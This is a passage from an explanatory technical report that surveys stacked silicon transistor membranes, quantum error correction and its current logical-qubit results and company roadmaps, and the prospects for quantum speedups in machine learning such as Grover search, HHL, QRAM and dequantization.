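Nanotubes may also be losing their main advantage for stacking. In May 2026 Qing Cao's group at the University of Illinois reported making the upper layers from ordinary crystalline silicon. The researchers add the foreign atoms while the silicon is on a separate wafer, peel off a membrane at most 10 nanometres thick, and roll it onto the finished circuits at no more than 200 °C. They built three layers of 625 transistors each, and 98 to 100% of the transistors worked. O'Boyle reports that they carried at least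 three to four times as much current as transistors made from other materials in monolithic stacks.

The silicon membranes still need higher voltages than normal chips, according to *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026). So far they come from a university laboratory, while SkyWater has made its nanotube stack in a commercial factory. Other groups are stacking oxide semiconductors for the same purpose. If the membranes reach production at normal voltages, low-temperature processing will no longer be a reason to choose nanotubes, which would then have to use less energy than silicon in the same position to be worth choosing.

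## Quantum computers and the cost of correcting their errors

Nanotubes and stacking would change how engineers build a chip, but a quantum computer does a different kind of arithmetic, on units called qubits. Qubits make errors far more often than transistors do, and correcting those errors takes up most of the machine's hardware and running time.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. If both are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state matching the result.

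Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative, so two contributions to the same result can cancel. Physicists call this interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a function marks one of these four values, say 10, and a program has to find out which. The smallest case of Grover's search algorithm does it like this:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
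|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put both qubits into an equal superposition | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Apply the function, which flips the sign of the marked amplitude | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Replace each amplitude a with 2 × average − a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average after the second step is ¼, so the last step turns ½ into 0 and −½ into 1. Measuring the qubits now gives 10 with certainty after one use of the function, whereas an ordinary program might need three.

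The program's second step acts on all four values at once, but measuring at that point would give each with probability ¼, which is no better than guessing. The program succeeds because the third step makes the wrong answers cancel. Popular accounts often leave out this cancellation and say that a quantum computer tries all answers at once and reads out the best. Researchers know how to arrange the cancellation for only some problems.

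The output is also small. A machine with n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, about a billion for 30 qubits, but measuring n qubits yields at most n classical bits. Measurement destroys the superposition, so getting another 30 bits requires running the whole program again.

### Checking qubits without reading them

The best quantum computers make errors in roughly one of every 500 to 1,000 two-qubit operations. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, expect useful work to begin at around 100 qubits with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Large chemistry and code-breaking programs would need more than 1,000 qubits and an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

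Ordinary computers protect data by keeping copies, but the unknown state of a qubit can't be copied, and measuring it destroys the superposition. Quantum error correction encodes one logical qubit across many physical qubits and measures only how those qubits relate to each other.

The simplest example is the repetition code, which *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) uses as a test case. With three data qubits, 000 stands for a logical 0 and 111 for a logical 1. A check qubit interacts with data qubits 1 and 2, and measuring it shows whether those two agree. A second check qubit does the same for 2 and 3. Neither measurement shows whether the data qubits are 0 or 1, so the superposition survives.

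If only the first check finds a disagreement, qubit 1 has probably flipped. If only the second does, it was probably qubit 3, and if both do, it was probably qubit 2. An ordinary computer works this out, in a step called decoding. But if qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the checks give the same results as if only qubit 3 had flipped. The decoder then flips qubit 3 as well, which completes a logical error. If each qubit flips with a small probability p, the probability of a logical error from any two qubits flipping is about 3p², or three in a million when p is 0.1%.

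The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering any check. A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so distance 3 corrects one and distance 7 corrects three. A code of distance 2 can detect an error but can't locate it.

The repetition code doesn't protect against phase flips, which reverse the sign of one of a qubit's amplitudes and so spoil the interference. Protecting against any single error takes at least five physical qubits, according to *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026). The most widely used code, the surface code, arranges its qubits in a grid and needs about 2d² of them for one logical qubit.

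Real errors are often small drifts in the amplitudes rather than complete flips. Measuring the check qubits turns each drift into either no error or a full flip, which the decoder can handle. The checks sometimes give wrong results, so the machine repeats them constantly and the decoder compares successive rounds.

### The threshold

Adding physical qubits also adds places where something can go wrong. Whether this helps depends on the physical error rate p and on a threshold that differs between codes:

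logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

When the physical error rate p is below the threshold, raising the code's distance by 2 divides the logical error rate by threshold ÷ p, a ratio called the suppression factor. Above the threshold, a larger code increases the logical error rate. The suppression factor was 2.14 on Google's Willow chip, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), and about 12 on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine Helios, according to *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026).

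This difference has a large effect on the number of qubits needed. Willow's distance-7 logical qubit failed in about 0.14% of rounds. If each step divides the error rate by 2.14, reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take 22 more steps, to distance 51, and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Helios had an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7. If each step divides that by 12, it would reach 10⁻¹⁰ in five more steps, with 433 physical qubits per logical qubit. Reaching 10⁻¹⁵ would take 937, so a machine with 1,000 such logical qubits would need nearly a million physical ones.

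These extrapolations assume that the suppression factor stays constant as the error rate falls. In 2024 Google ran large repetition codes and found that bursts of errors, which hit many qubits together about once an hour, kept the error rate from falling below around 10⁻¹⁰.

### Gates that use up prepared states

Some logical gates are easy to perform because, in certain codes, applying the same physical gate to every qubit in the block performs that gate on the logical qubit. One faulty physical gate then damages only one qubit in the block. The colour code that Lavasani and colleagues used can perform all the Clifford gates this way.

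A quantum computer needs at least one gate besides the Clifford gates, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any program made only of Clifford gates. The usual choice is the T gate, which rotates the phase of one amplitude by an eighth of a turn. Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in 2009 that no error-correcting code can do every necessary gate by the easy method.

The usual solution is to prepare extra qubits in a "magic state", test them, throw away the bad ones and use up one good state for each T gate. Using the state involves a measurement, and its result determines whether the machine must apply another gate. The decoder therefore has to finish before the program can continue.

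Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* reports that Google prepared magic states on Willow with 99.99% fidelity in October 2026, keeping about 8% of the attempts. An error rate of one in 10,000 is still a million times too high for a program that needs an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Machines can combine many imperfect magic states into a few better ones, but this takes more qubits and time.

### The speed of a logical operation

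A logic gate on a modern silicon chip switches in a few picoseconds. A logical operation takes millions of times longer on a superconducting quantum computer, the fastest of the leading types. The slowdown builds up in three stages.

A physical gate between two superconducting qubits takes tens of nanoseconds. A shorter microwave pulse would contain a wider range of frequencies, which would push the qubits into energy levels other than the two used for 0 and 1. A round of error checks takes about a microsecond because it needs several gates in sequence and then a measurement lasting hundreds of nanoseconds. A surface-code gate between two logical qubits works by measuring new checks along their shared edge. Because one wrong check could give a wrong logical result, the machine repeats these checks for about d rounds, where d is the code distance. At distance 25, the gate takes about 25 microseconds.

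Ion and atom machines are slower because they physically move their qubits. Quantinuum's machine shuttles charged atoms between zones and cools them again after each move. Neutral-atom machines carry atoms in focused laser beams and read them by collecting the faint light the atoms give off. The times below are approximate, and the neutral-atom figure is a common design assumption.

| Type of machine | One round of checks | 25 rounds |
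|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 1 microsecond | 25 microseconds |
| Neutral atoms | 1 millisecond | 25 milliseconds |
| Trapped ions (Helios) | several milliseconds | over 0.1 seconds |

The Helios figure follows from the decoders' speed. Two neural networks that Lavasani and colleagues tested took 0.35 and 0.52 milliseconds per round at distance 7, about a tenth of the time the checks took.

The last column is too pessimistic for ions and atoms. These machines can bring any two qubits together, so they can also use the easy method for gates between logical qubits, without waiting d rounds. In the Helios experiments, one round of checks followed every seven logical gates. Each gate is still dozens of times slower than on a superconducting machine. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, considers speed the machine's main constraint now.

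Useful quantum programs need billions of operations, according to Troyer and colleagues. A billion operations run one after another would take about seven hours at 25 microseconds each, or nearly 12 days at a millisecond each. An H100 does a billion arithmetic operations in about a microsecond.

### IBM's logical circuit

In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation that used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. They described it as beyond the reach of leading classical methods.

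In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, simulated IBM's circuit in 37 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs. Because the qubits formed an open chain, the simulation could sweep from one end to the other without storing the full set of amplitudes. IBM's team then closed the chain into a ring, which defeats this method.

The revised experiment in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) encoded 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones and ran 2,336 two-qubit operations and 314 T gates. The effective error rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ per two-qubit operation, a tenth of the physical rate. No known classical method can simulate the circuit in a reasonable time.

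But the experiment only detected errors, although IBM's announcement refers to error correction. Whenever a check failed, the researchers discarded the run. They kept 0.038% of the runs, or about one in 2,600, which left 1,389 samples after 14.5 minutes. The fraction kept shrinks exponentially as programs grow. Doubling the circuit's length would square it, to about one in seven million, and collecting the same number of samples would take nearly four weeks even if each run took no longer. Martiel and colleagues themselves write that error detection can't scale indefinitely.

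The T gates were also much easier to perform than those in a fully protected program. On IBM's hardware a physical T gate only changes the timing of later pulses, so it adds practically no error. The team put these gates where they wouldn't disturb the checks, and needed no magic states. The task, drawing random strings of bits from the circuit's output, has no practical use.

### Quantinuum's record

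The Helios result is on a much smaller scale but closer to what a large machine needs. Lavasani and colleagues protected one logical qubit with 73 of the machine's 98 physical qubits and discarded no runs. In 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, the logical qubit failed three times:

3 ÷ 29,000 ÷ 20.5 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per round

The extra half round accounts for errors in preparing the qubit. With only three failures, the true rate could easily be anywhere between three and nine in a million.

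Much of the progress came from dealing with leakage, in which an ion enters one of six energy levels that represent neither 0 nor 1. Any gate that involves a leaked ion can spread errors to other ions. Lasers now push leaked ions back while the machine is cooling them anyway, so the correction adds no time. This reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

The record error rate is for storing a qubit through one round of checks, so Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, was generous in describing it as "up to a million operations with five errors" (Stevens, 2026, *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*). For gates on two logical qubits, the team measured an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 70 errors in a million, at distance 5. This is still 13 times lower than for the same gates without protection. The longest sequences had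 209 random gates, all Clifford gates, and the researchers decoded everything afterwards instead of while the machine was running.

Other codes can use fewer qubits. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits in 20 data qubits on Helios, with an error rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per logical qubit per round. They plan to make magic states in a separate surface code and transfer them to the compact code, and have shown that the two codes can share an entangled state.

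### Neutral atoms

Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits, announced in September 2026, used 80 atoms and a code of distance 2, which can detect errors but not correct them, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. NVIDIA describes an earlier experiment with Infleqtion in which four physical qubits held two logical ones. A single flip makes the number of 1s odd, which shows that an error occurred but not which qubit to repair. Like IBM's, such a machine has to restart its computation after every error it detects.

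*Neutral atom quantum computing* describes a neutral-atom system with up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4. The system also ran surface codes up to distance 5, with a suppression factor of 2.14, the same as Willow's. Atoms sometimes escape from their traps during a computation, but *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) shows that a machine can replace them and keep correcting errors for longer than a single atom normally lasts. Most of this work protects stored qubits, and *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) notes that computing on them under the same protection is harder.

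### Roadmaps

Quantum Brief tracks 50 milestones from 21 companies and counts 27 as delivered, 21 as still to come and two as late. These counts may overstate how well the companies have done, because some set no dates and some deliveries are confirmed only by the company itself. The table also includes targets that IBM published in 2025 and Quantinuum in 2024.

| Developer | Target | Date or status |
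|---|---|---|
| Google | Error correction below the threshold | Delivered in 2024 |
| Google | Logical qubit with one error in a million | No date |
| Google | One million physical qubits | No date |
| IBM | Chip with 1,121 physical qubits | Delivered in 2023 |
| IBM | 200 logical qubits, 100 million operations | 2029 |
| IBM | 2,000 logical qubits, a billion operations | 2033 |
| Quantinuum | Fully error-corrected machine | 2029 |
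| Infleqtion | 30 logical qubits | Delivered in 2026, with error detection only |
| Infleqtion | 100 logical qubits | 2028 |
| Infleqtion | More than 1,000 logical qubits | 2030 |

The wording of a target can matter more than the number of qubits. Infleqtion aimed for ten logical qubits with error correction in 2026. In September 2025 it announced 12 with error detection rather than correction, and called itself ahead of schedule. IBM delivered its 1,121-qubit chip on time, but ran this year's experiment on a smaller, more accurate one.

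IBM's 2029 target looks very ambitious. It requires about 40,000 times as many operations as the July circuit, and the machine would have to correct its errors instead of discarding runs. The error rate would have to be no higher than about 10⁻⁸ per operation, and even that would mean one error per program on average.

In *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the number of qubits in neutral-atom computers has grown about 1.8-fold a year, while gate errors have fallen by about 40% a year. They expect useful machines to need 100,000 to a million physical qubits. The largest arrays held about 6,000 atoms in 2025, so at that pace they would reach 100,000 around 2030 and a million around 2034. However, the largest arrays usually don't have the best gates, and controlling a million atoms with lasers will probably require new optical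 chips.

### Judging a logical qubit

Since companies use "logical qubit" for very different things, Troyer and colleagues, who work at the quantum computing developers Microsoft and Qolab, propose four conditions for calling one scalable:

1. Repeated error correction keeps it going throughout the computation.
2. It supports every type of gate, with decoding fast enough to steer the program.
3. Its error rate falls predictably as it gets more physical qubits.
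4. There is a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of them without losing quality.

IBM's and Infleqtion's results fail the first condition because they only detect errors. Quantinuum's result meets the first condition over 20 rounds and clearly meets the third, but it meets only part of the second because it lacks T gates and live decoding. Helios is too small to test the fourth.

The fourth condition also sets a numerical limit, allowing the number of physical qubits per logical qubit to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the accuracy. Read strictly, this limit rules out the surface code and Quantinuum's colour code, because their size grows with the square of that logarithm. Lowering the error rate from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵ increases the logarithm 1.5-fold, but it more than doubled the colour code in the earlier estimate, from 433 qubits to 937. Newer codes that connect distant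 qubits can stay within the limit. Ion and atom machines suit these codes because such machines can move their qubits.

Even a scalable logical qubit may not be useful. Menssen and colleagues use "practical quantum advantage" only for a correct computation that no available classical hardware can do, that uses an algorithm with better scaling, and that matters to people other than the machine's builders. IBM's random strings don't meet the last condition. The US defence research agency DARPA asks instead whether a computation is worth more than it costs. Atom Computing reported in October 2026 that it had reached the final stage of DARPA's programme for assessing which designs could meet that standard.

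## Whether a quantum computer could do the arithmetic of machine learning faster

Because error correction makes each quantum operation so slow, a quantum computer could speed up machine learning only by needing far fewer operations than a GPU. People who expect this usually have Grover's algorithm or the HHL algorithm in mind. Grover's algorithm searches a set of candidates in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. HHL, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, solves certain systems of linear equations in exponentially fewer steps.

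### Grover's search

Grover's algorithm takes a function that tests whether a candidate is the right one, and returns a candidate that passes. The earlier example had four candidates and needed one function call. With N candidates, the right one starts with an amplitude of 1/√N. Each round calls the function once and at first adds about 2/√N to that amplitude, so bringing it close to 1 takes about 0.8 × √N rounds. For a million candidates, that is roughly 785 calls, compared with an average of 500,000 for a classical program that tries them one by one.

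Grover's algorithm searches for an input that makes a function return a desired result. It offers a quadratic speedup, so a search that takes X calls to the function on a quantum computer takes around X² on a classical one. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if the function has no structure to exploit. The function has to run on the quantum computer itself, because it acts on a superposition of candidate inputs. A search for the best training settings for a neural network would therefore have to evaluate the network in slow quantum arithmetic.

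### Solving linear equations with HHL

The HHL algorithm solves Ax = b, where A is a table of N × N numbers, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the unknown list. It relies on the fact that A only stretches or shrinks certain directions, its eigenvectors, each by its own factor. If b contains equal parts of two eigenvectors that A multiplies by 1 and by ½, x contains twice as much of the second. HHL does this division for all the eigenvectors at once:

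1. Store b as the amplitudes of log₂ N qubits.
2. Write each eigenvector's factor into some extra qubits.
3. Rotate one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the factor.
4. Undo step 2 and measure the rotated qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold x as their amplitudes. If it is 0, the run has failed.

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, give the running time as roughly

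log(N) × s² × κ² ÷ ε

Here s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the permitted error, and κ is the condition number, the largest factor by which A stretches a vector divided by the smallest. A good classical method takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps. HHL is therefore much faster when N is very large, but only if A has few nonzero entries and the machine can compute them quickly, κ is small, and there is a fast way to prepare b.

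Suppose a system has a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and an allowed error ε of 1%. Ignoring constant factors, HHL needs about 3 billion steps, or eight hours at 10 microseconds each. The classical method multiplies by the matrix about 46 times. If each nonzero entry takes eight bytes, a B200 can read the matrix 46 times in about half a second. With a billion times as many equations, HHL would take only twice as long, while the B200 would need about 15 years. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later replaced the factor of 1/ε in the number of steps with a power of its logarithm, so high accuracy requires far fewer steps.

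Measuring the qubits after a successful run gives only one position in the list x, chosen with a probability proportional to the square of the number there. Harrow and colleagues point out that reading all N numbers takes at least N runs, which eliminates the speedup. HHL therefore suits people who want a summary of x, such as the total weight of some of its entries.

### Loading the data

A matrix that describes a physical system may come from a short formula, but a trained model's weights and its training data must be read from memory. *Quantum Machine Learning* (Biamonte, Wittek and colleagues, 2018) lists an exponential speedup for fitting lines to data and for support vector machines, an older classification method. Both speedups require quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that reads classical data into superposition.

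In an idealised ordinary memory, an address steers a signal down a branching tree of switches to the right cell. A memory with a million cells has about a million switches, but only 20 of them lie on the path. In a QRAM the address is a superposition, and each part of it takes a different path. The control system can't check which switches are in use, because that would measure the address and destroy the superposition, so it has to act on every switch. The number of operations per query therefore grows with the size of the memory.

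That eliminates the advantage of Grover's algorithm for searching stored data. Finding one of N records takes √N queries, and if each query takes N operations, the total is N^1.5, which is worse than reading all N records once. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) notes that protecting each of these operations against errors removes the quantum advantage in many cases, including this one.

The hardware would also be huge. *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that querying 8 gigabytes in superposition, enough to hold only a small fraction of a 70-billion-weight model, would take quadrillions of physical qubits. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) describes a working QRAM on a superconducting chip. That QRAM held at most eight bits.

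In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) also object that a large QRAM needs roughly one classical processor for every few qubits, to control them and correct their errors, and that those processors could instead work on the original problem in parallel. They prove that, for a general class of matrix problems that includes HHL's, any quantum algorithm needs at least about as many QRAM queries as a classical one needs matrix multiplications. With as many processors as the QRAM needs, a classical multiplication takes about as long as a query, so the quantum advantage disappears for dense matrices at every scale they considered. It survives for sparse matrices only if wires are costly and signals travel instantly, which they call their least realistic case.

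The objection fails if the QRAM is passive, meaning that a query runs through it without outside control, as in ordinary memory. Jaques and Rattew thought a passive QRAM that needs few resources was unlikely with the designs available in 2023. In October 2026, Jain, Dalzell and Hann published a blueprint for one in *Scalable Passive QRAM*. Its qubits have fixed connections, and exciting a single "start" qubit sets off the whole query. The energy per query grows only with the logarithm of the memory size. Jain and colleagues consider it conceivable that one 300-millimetre wafer, cooled to 14 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, could hold about 500 megabytes. Nobody has built it, and the layout and some of the connections still need designing.

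A passive QRAM would also make errors. Dalzell and colleagues found a way to use a noisy one in an error-corrected program, but their method requires an ordinary computer to rewrite the entire dataset once for each bit of the address, or 32 times for 500 megabytes. Just reading that much data 32 times takes a B200 about 2 milliseconds, long enough for it to do nearly five trillion arithmetic operations. In that time the quantum program would have made a single query. Jain and colleagues accept that their design doesn't yet justify assuming that QRAM needs few resources.

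### One GPU against 10,000 logical qubits

This section sets aside the data problem and considers only the speed of arithmetic. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares one classical chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical gate. The classical chip is either Nvidia's A100 or a custom chip filled with arithmetic units that has as many transistors as the A100.

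| | A100 | Custom chip | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in and out (Gbit/s) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 195 trillion | 550 trillion | 10,500 |
| Single-bit logic operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 77,000 trillion | 235,000 |

If each of a quantum computer's 10,000 qubits takes in one bit every 10 microseconds, reading a 70-billion-weight model once takes 19 minutes, compared with 17.5 milliseconds on a B200.

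The arithmetic rate is low because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 200 gates in sequence, or 2 milliseconds, even if the machine handles only the 10 bits that hold most of each number's precision. One multiplier uses about 474 logical qubits, nearly 90% of them to prepare magic states. Only 21 multipliers fit on the machine, so it can do 21 ÷ 0.002 = 10,500 multiplications per second.

Now suppose a quantum program calls a function N times and a classical one needs N^k calls, where k is 2 for a quadratic speedup. Each call takes M operations. If one operation takes t_q seconds on the quantum machine and t_c on the classical chip, the total times are

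quantum: N × M × t_q

classical: N^k × M × t_c

The quantum computer is faster only if N^(k−1) is more than t_q ÷ t_c. Hoefler and colleagues also want an answer within a million seconds, or about 12 days, so N × M × t_q must be at most 10⁶. Putting the smallest useful N into this limit gives the largest function that the quantum computer can afford:

M ≤ 10⁶ × (t_c ÷ t_q^k)^(1/(k−1))

For a quadratic speedup this is simply 10⁶ × t_c ÷ t_q². With the custom chip,

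M ≤ 10⁶ × 10,500² ÷ 550 trillion ≈ 0.2

The function could contain at most a fifth of one multiplication. With one whole multiplication, the quantum computer would take about two months to pull ahead. Against the A100 itself, the limit is 0.57 of a multiplication, which is still less than one. If the function uses only single-bit logic, the limit is 68 operations, too few to multiply two 16-bit numbers.

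Most of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues ignore the time additions take and let any two qubits interact without delay. They favour the classical chip by assuming that it can use all its arithmetic units at once. If every operation had to wait for the one before, the A100 would be about 100,000 times slower, but the quantum computer could still do only a few thousand operations per call if it were to be faster. Hoefler and colleagues call that case extremely unrealistic, and neural networks are among the programs least like it.

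### Newer chips, faster gates and clusters

The B200's rated 2,250 trillion operations per second count a multiplication and an addition separately. Counting each pair as one operation, as Hoefler and colleagues do, gives 1,125 trillion. The table below shows the resulting limits for a quadratic speedup, with 10,000 logical qubits in every row.

| Logical gate time | Classical rival | 16-bit operations per call |
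|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | Custom A100-sized chip | 0.2 |
| 10 microseconds | One B200 | 0.1 |
| 25 microseconds | One B200 | 0.016 |
| 1 microsecond | Custom A100-sized chip | 20 |
| 1 microsecond | One B200 | 10 |
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 B200s | 0.01 |

The limit grows with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so making its gates ten times faster raises the limit a hundredfold, while a classical chip that is ten times faster lowers it only tenfold. But the logical gates described in the previous section take about 25 microseconds on a superconducting machine, which is slower than Hoefler and colleagues assumed.

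A 70-billion-weight model needs 70 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which is far above these limits. The imagined quantum computer would have to do arithmetic about 850,000 times as fast as assumed to search over a function of that size and beat one B200 within 12 days.

In practice, a quantum computer would compete with a cluster of GPUs, and adding machines speeds up a classical search much more than a quantum one. A thousand GPUs can split the candidates evenly and finish a thousand times sooner than one GPU. A thousand quantum computers can split them too, but each needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of its share, so they finish only about 32 times sooner than one quantum computer.

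In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) compare a quantum computer with GPUs of equal cost and estimate that the quantum computer is slower by a factor of 10¹³. Slower gates account for a factor of 1,000, error correction for a factor of 100, and the GPUs' parallel operations for the remaining 10⁸. They find that using Grover's algorithm to choose training settings would be faster only if there were at least about 10²⁴ combinations to try. The largest such search they know of in deep learning ran several hundred experiments.

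### Tang's classical shortcut

An exponential speedup could overcome even a factor of 10¹³, but some of the exponential speedups proposed for machine learning have turned out to depend on an unfair comparison. The best-known case is a recommendation algorithm that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016. It uses a large table of users' ratings to suggest a product to one user. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, while every classical method known at the time had to read at least a whole row.

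The algorithm needs the ratings stored in a tree that holds the sums of their squares. Suppose a user's ratings of four products are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The tree has their squares, 1, 4, 4 and 16, on the bottom level, 5 and 20 on the next level, and 25 at the top. With this tree, a quantum computer can quickly load the ratings as amplitudes. If it then measures the resulting state, it gets the fourth product with probability 16/25, or 64%.

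An ordinary computer can do the same with a random number generator. It starts at the top of the tree and goes right with probability 20/25, then right again with probability 16/20, which also gives 64%. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that such samples are enough for the whole task. Tang's program picks a small number of rows this way, works out the main patterns of taste from them, and draws a recommendation from the user's row of the simplified table. Its running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, which Tang had set out to prove was impossible for a classical algorithm.

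*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) uses the term dequantization for finding a classical algorithm in this way. Tang's version relies on users falling into a few types, and it was impractical as published because the number of steps grows with roughly the twelfth power of the number of types. Ten types would mean about a trillion steps before counting the other factors. Tang expected the true exponents to be much smaller.

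Dequantization removed the exponential gap but left others. According to Jaques and Rattew, many quantum algorithms would still have at least a quartic speedup over their dequantized versions if QRAM took few resources to run. Dequantization works mainly on matrices with few underlying patterns. It doesn't cover HHL in general, since Harrow and colleagues proved that solving sparse, well-conditioned equations can reproduce any quantum computation. A fast classical method for all such equations would therefore remove most of the reason to build quantum computers.

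### Larger speedups and smaller inputs

Hoefler and colleagues note that these arguments rule out quadratic speedups on large datasets but leave many other problems open. Their formula allows 45,800 sixteen-bit operations per call with a cubic speedup and 2.8 million with a quartic one. Even against 1,000 B200s, the limits would be about 1,000 and 220,000. Hoefler's group expects the first useful applications in chemistry and materials science, where a short description of a molecule can require an enormous calculation.

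Speedups beyond quadratic need some structure in the problem. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (Kapit, Love and colleagues, 2025) describes several such speedups for optimisation problems in which even a roughly good answer is hard to find. In simulations, one method's chance of success stayed nearly constant as the problems grew, while an older quantum method's fell exponentially. Kapit, who helped develop the new method, thinks it will probably fail on some larger problems, because otherwise quantum computers could solve a class of problems that most theorists believe they can't.

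These methods suit the machine-learning task of choosing which measurements from cancer patients a model should use. Each measurement needs one qubit to represent whether it is included, so the input and the answer are both short. The task starts to become difficult for classical methods at a few hundred measurements if the program also considers how the measurements interact. A quantum method could therefore be valuable in medicine, but this task is a very small part of what AI accelerators do.

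Clustering is closer to large-scale AI, because developers group similar documents to remove duplicates from training data. Gundlach and colleagues describe a quantum clustering method whose running time barely depends on the number of documents. It returns only the centre of each group. This is one of the more promising uses they examine, but it needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups.

Real data also have patterns that could reduce the number of gates needed to load them. Herrero Gómez, Jimeno Morenilla and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum data loading from the learned shared structure of real signals*, trained a loader on examples from a dataset, so that one fixed circuit with a few adjustable numbers could prepare every new signal. At 99.5% accuracy, it used about a fifth as many two-qubit gates as exact loading. As signals grew from 128 to 2,048 values, the gate count for exact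 loading rose 16-fold, while the trained loader's less than doubled.

The loader met its accuracy target in 117 of 140 test cases, but in none of those with electrocardiograms. The signals were also tiny compared with a language model, and it isn't clear that billions of trained weights have enough in common to compress this way. Another approach, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM by processing random samples as they arrive.

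### Quantum transformers and training

Language models use a design called the transformer, and several groups have translated parts of it into quantum algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how many steps these could save. The best quantum method they found for multiplying two full matrices of width N with error ε takes about N²/ε steps instead of N³. For GPT-3's width of 12,288 and an error of 1%, that is about 120 times fewer. For attention over a million tokens, where each token is relevant to only 100 others, the saving is about a hundredfold. Both savings are far too small to offset a slowdown of 10¹³, and the matrix method also needs QRAM for stored weights.

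Neural networks are also difficult because quantum gates can change amplitudes only linearly, while a network applies a non-linear function between layers. Earlier designs, including a transformer, handled this by measuring the qubits after each layer and loading the results back in. *Quantum Machine Learning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial written partly by that transformer's designers, analyses an error-corrected quantum transformer and gives its speedup as quadratic.

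Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, show how to run several layers without measuring between them. Rattew also co-wrote the critique of QRAM, and here they give separate results with and without it. For an image-recognition network, they prove a quadratic speedup with no QRAM and a quartic one with the weights in QRAM, both for shallow networks only. With the inputs in QRAM too, the time grows with a power of log(N/ε), where N is the size of the input and ε is the allowed error. The output is one random draw from the network's answers, which would also suit a language model choosing its next token.

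This is probably the best theoretical case for quantum inference, but the time also grows exponentially with the number of layers, and large language models have dozens. For a million inputs and an error of 1%, log₂(N/ε) is about 27. Even if each layer multiplies the time by only 27, three layers take about 20,000 steps and ten take 2 × 10¹⁴. A B200 can do 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in a tenth of a second.

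Experiments remain small. *Quantum Attention by Overlap Interference* (2026) reports a quantum form of attention that learned to predict simple sequences, but only in simulation on an ordinary computer. It worked on the behaviour of interacting quantum particles as well as on classical data. Quantum data avoid the problem of loading classical data into a quantum computer.

Proposals for training have even more conditions attached. One would have a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, but it requires most weights to be zero and the learning steps to be small. Another uses HHL and QRAM to calculate the outputs a very wide network would give after training, and its designers checked that a standard set of handwritten digits meets the method's conditions. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this should count as training, because the method gives the network's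 outputs without producing weights that an ordinary chip could use.

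## Quantum learning methods built to avoid loading the data

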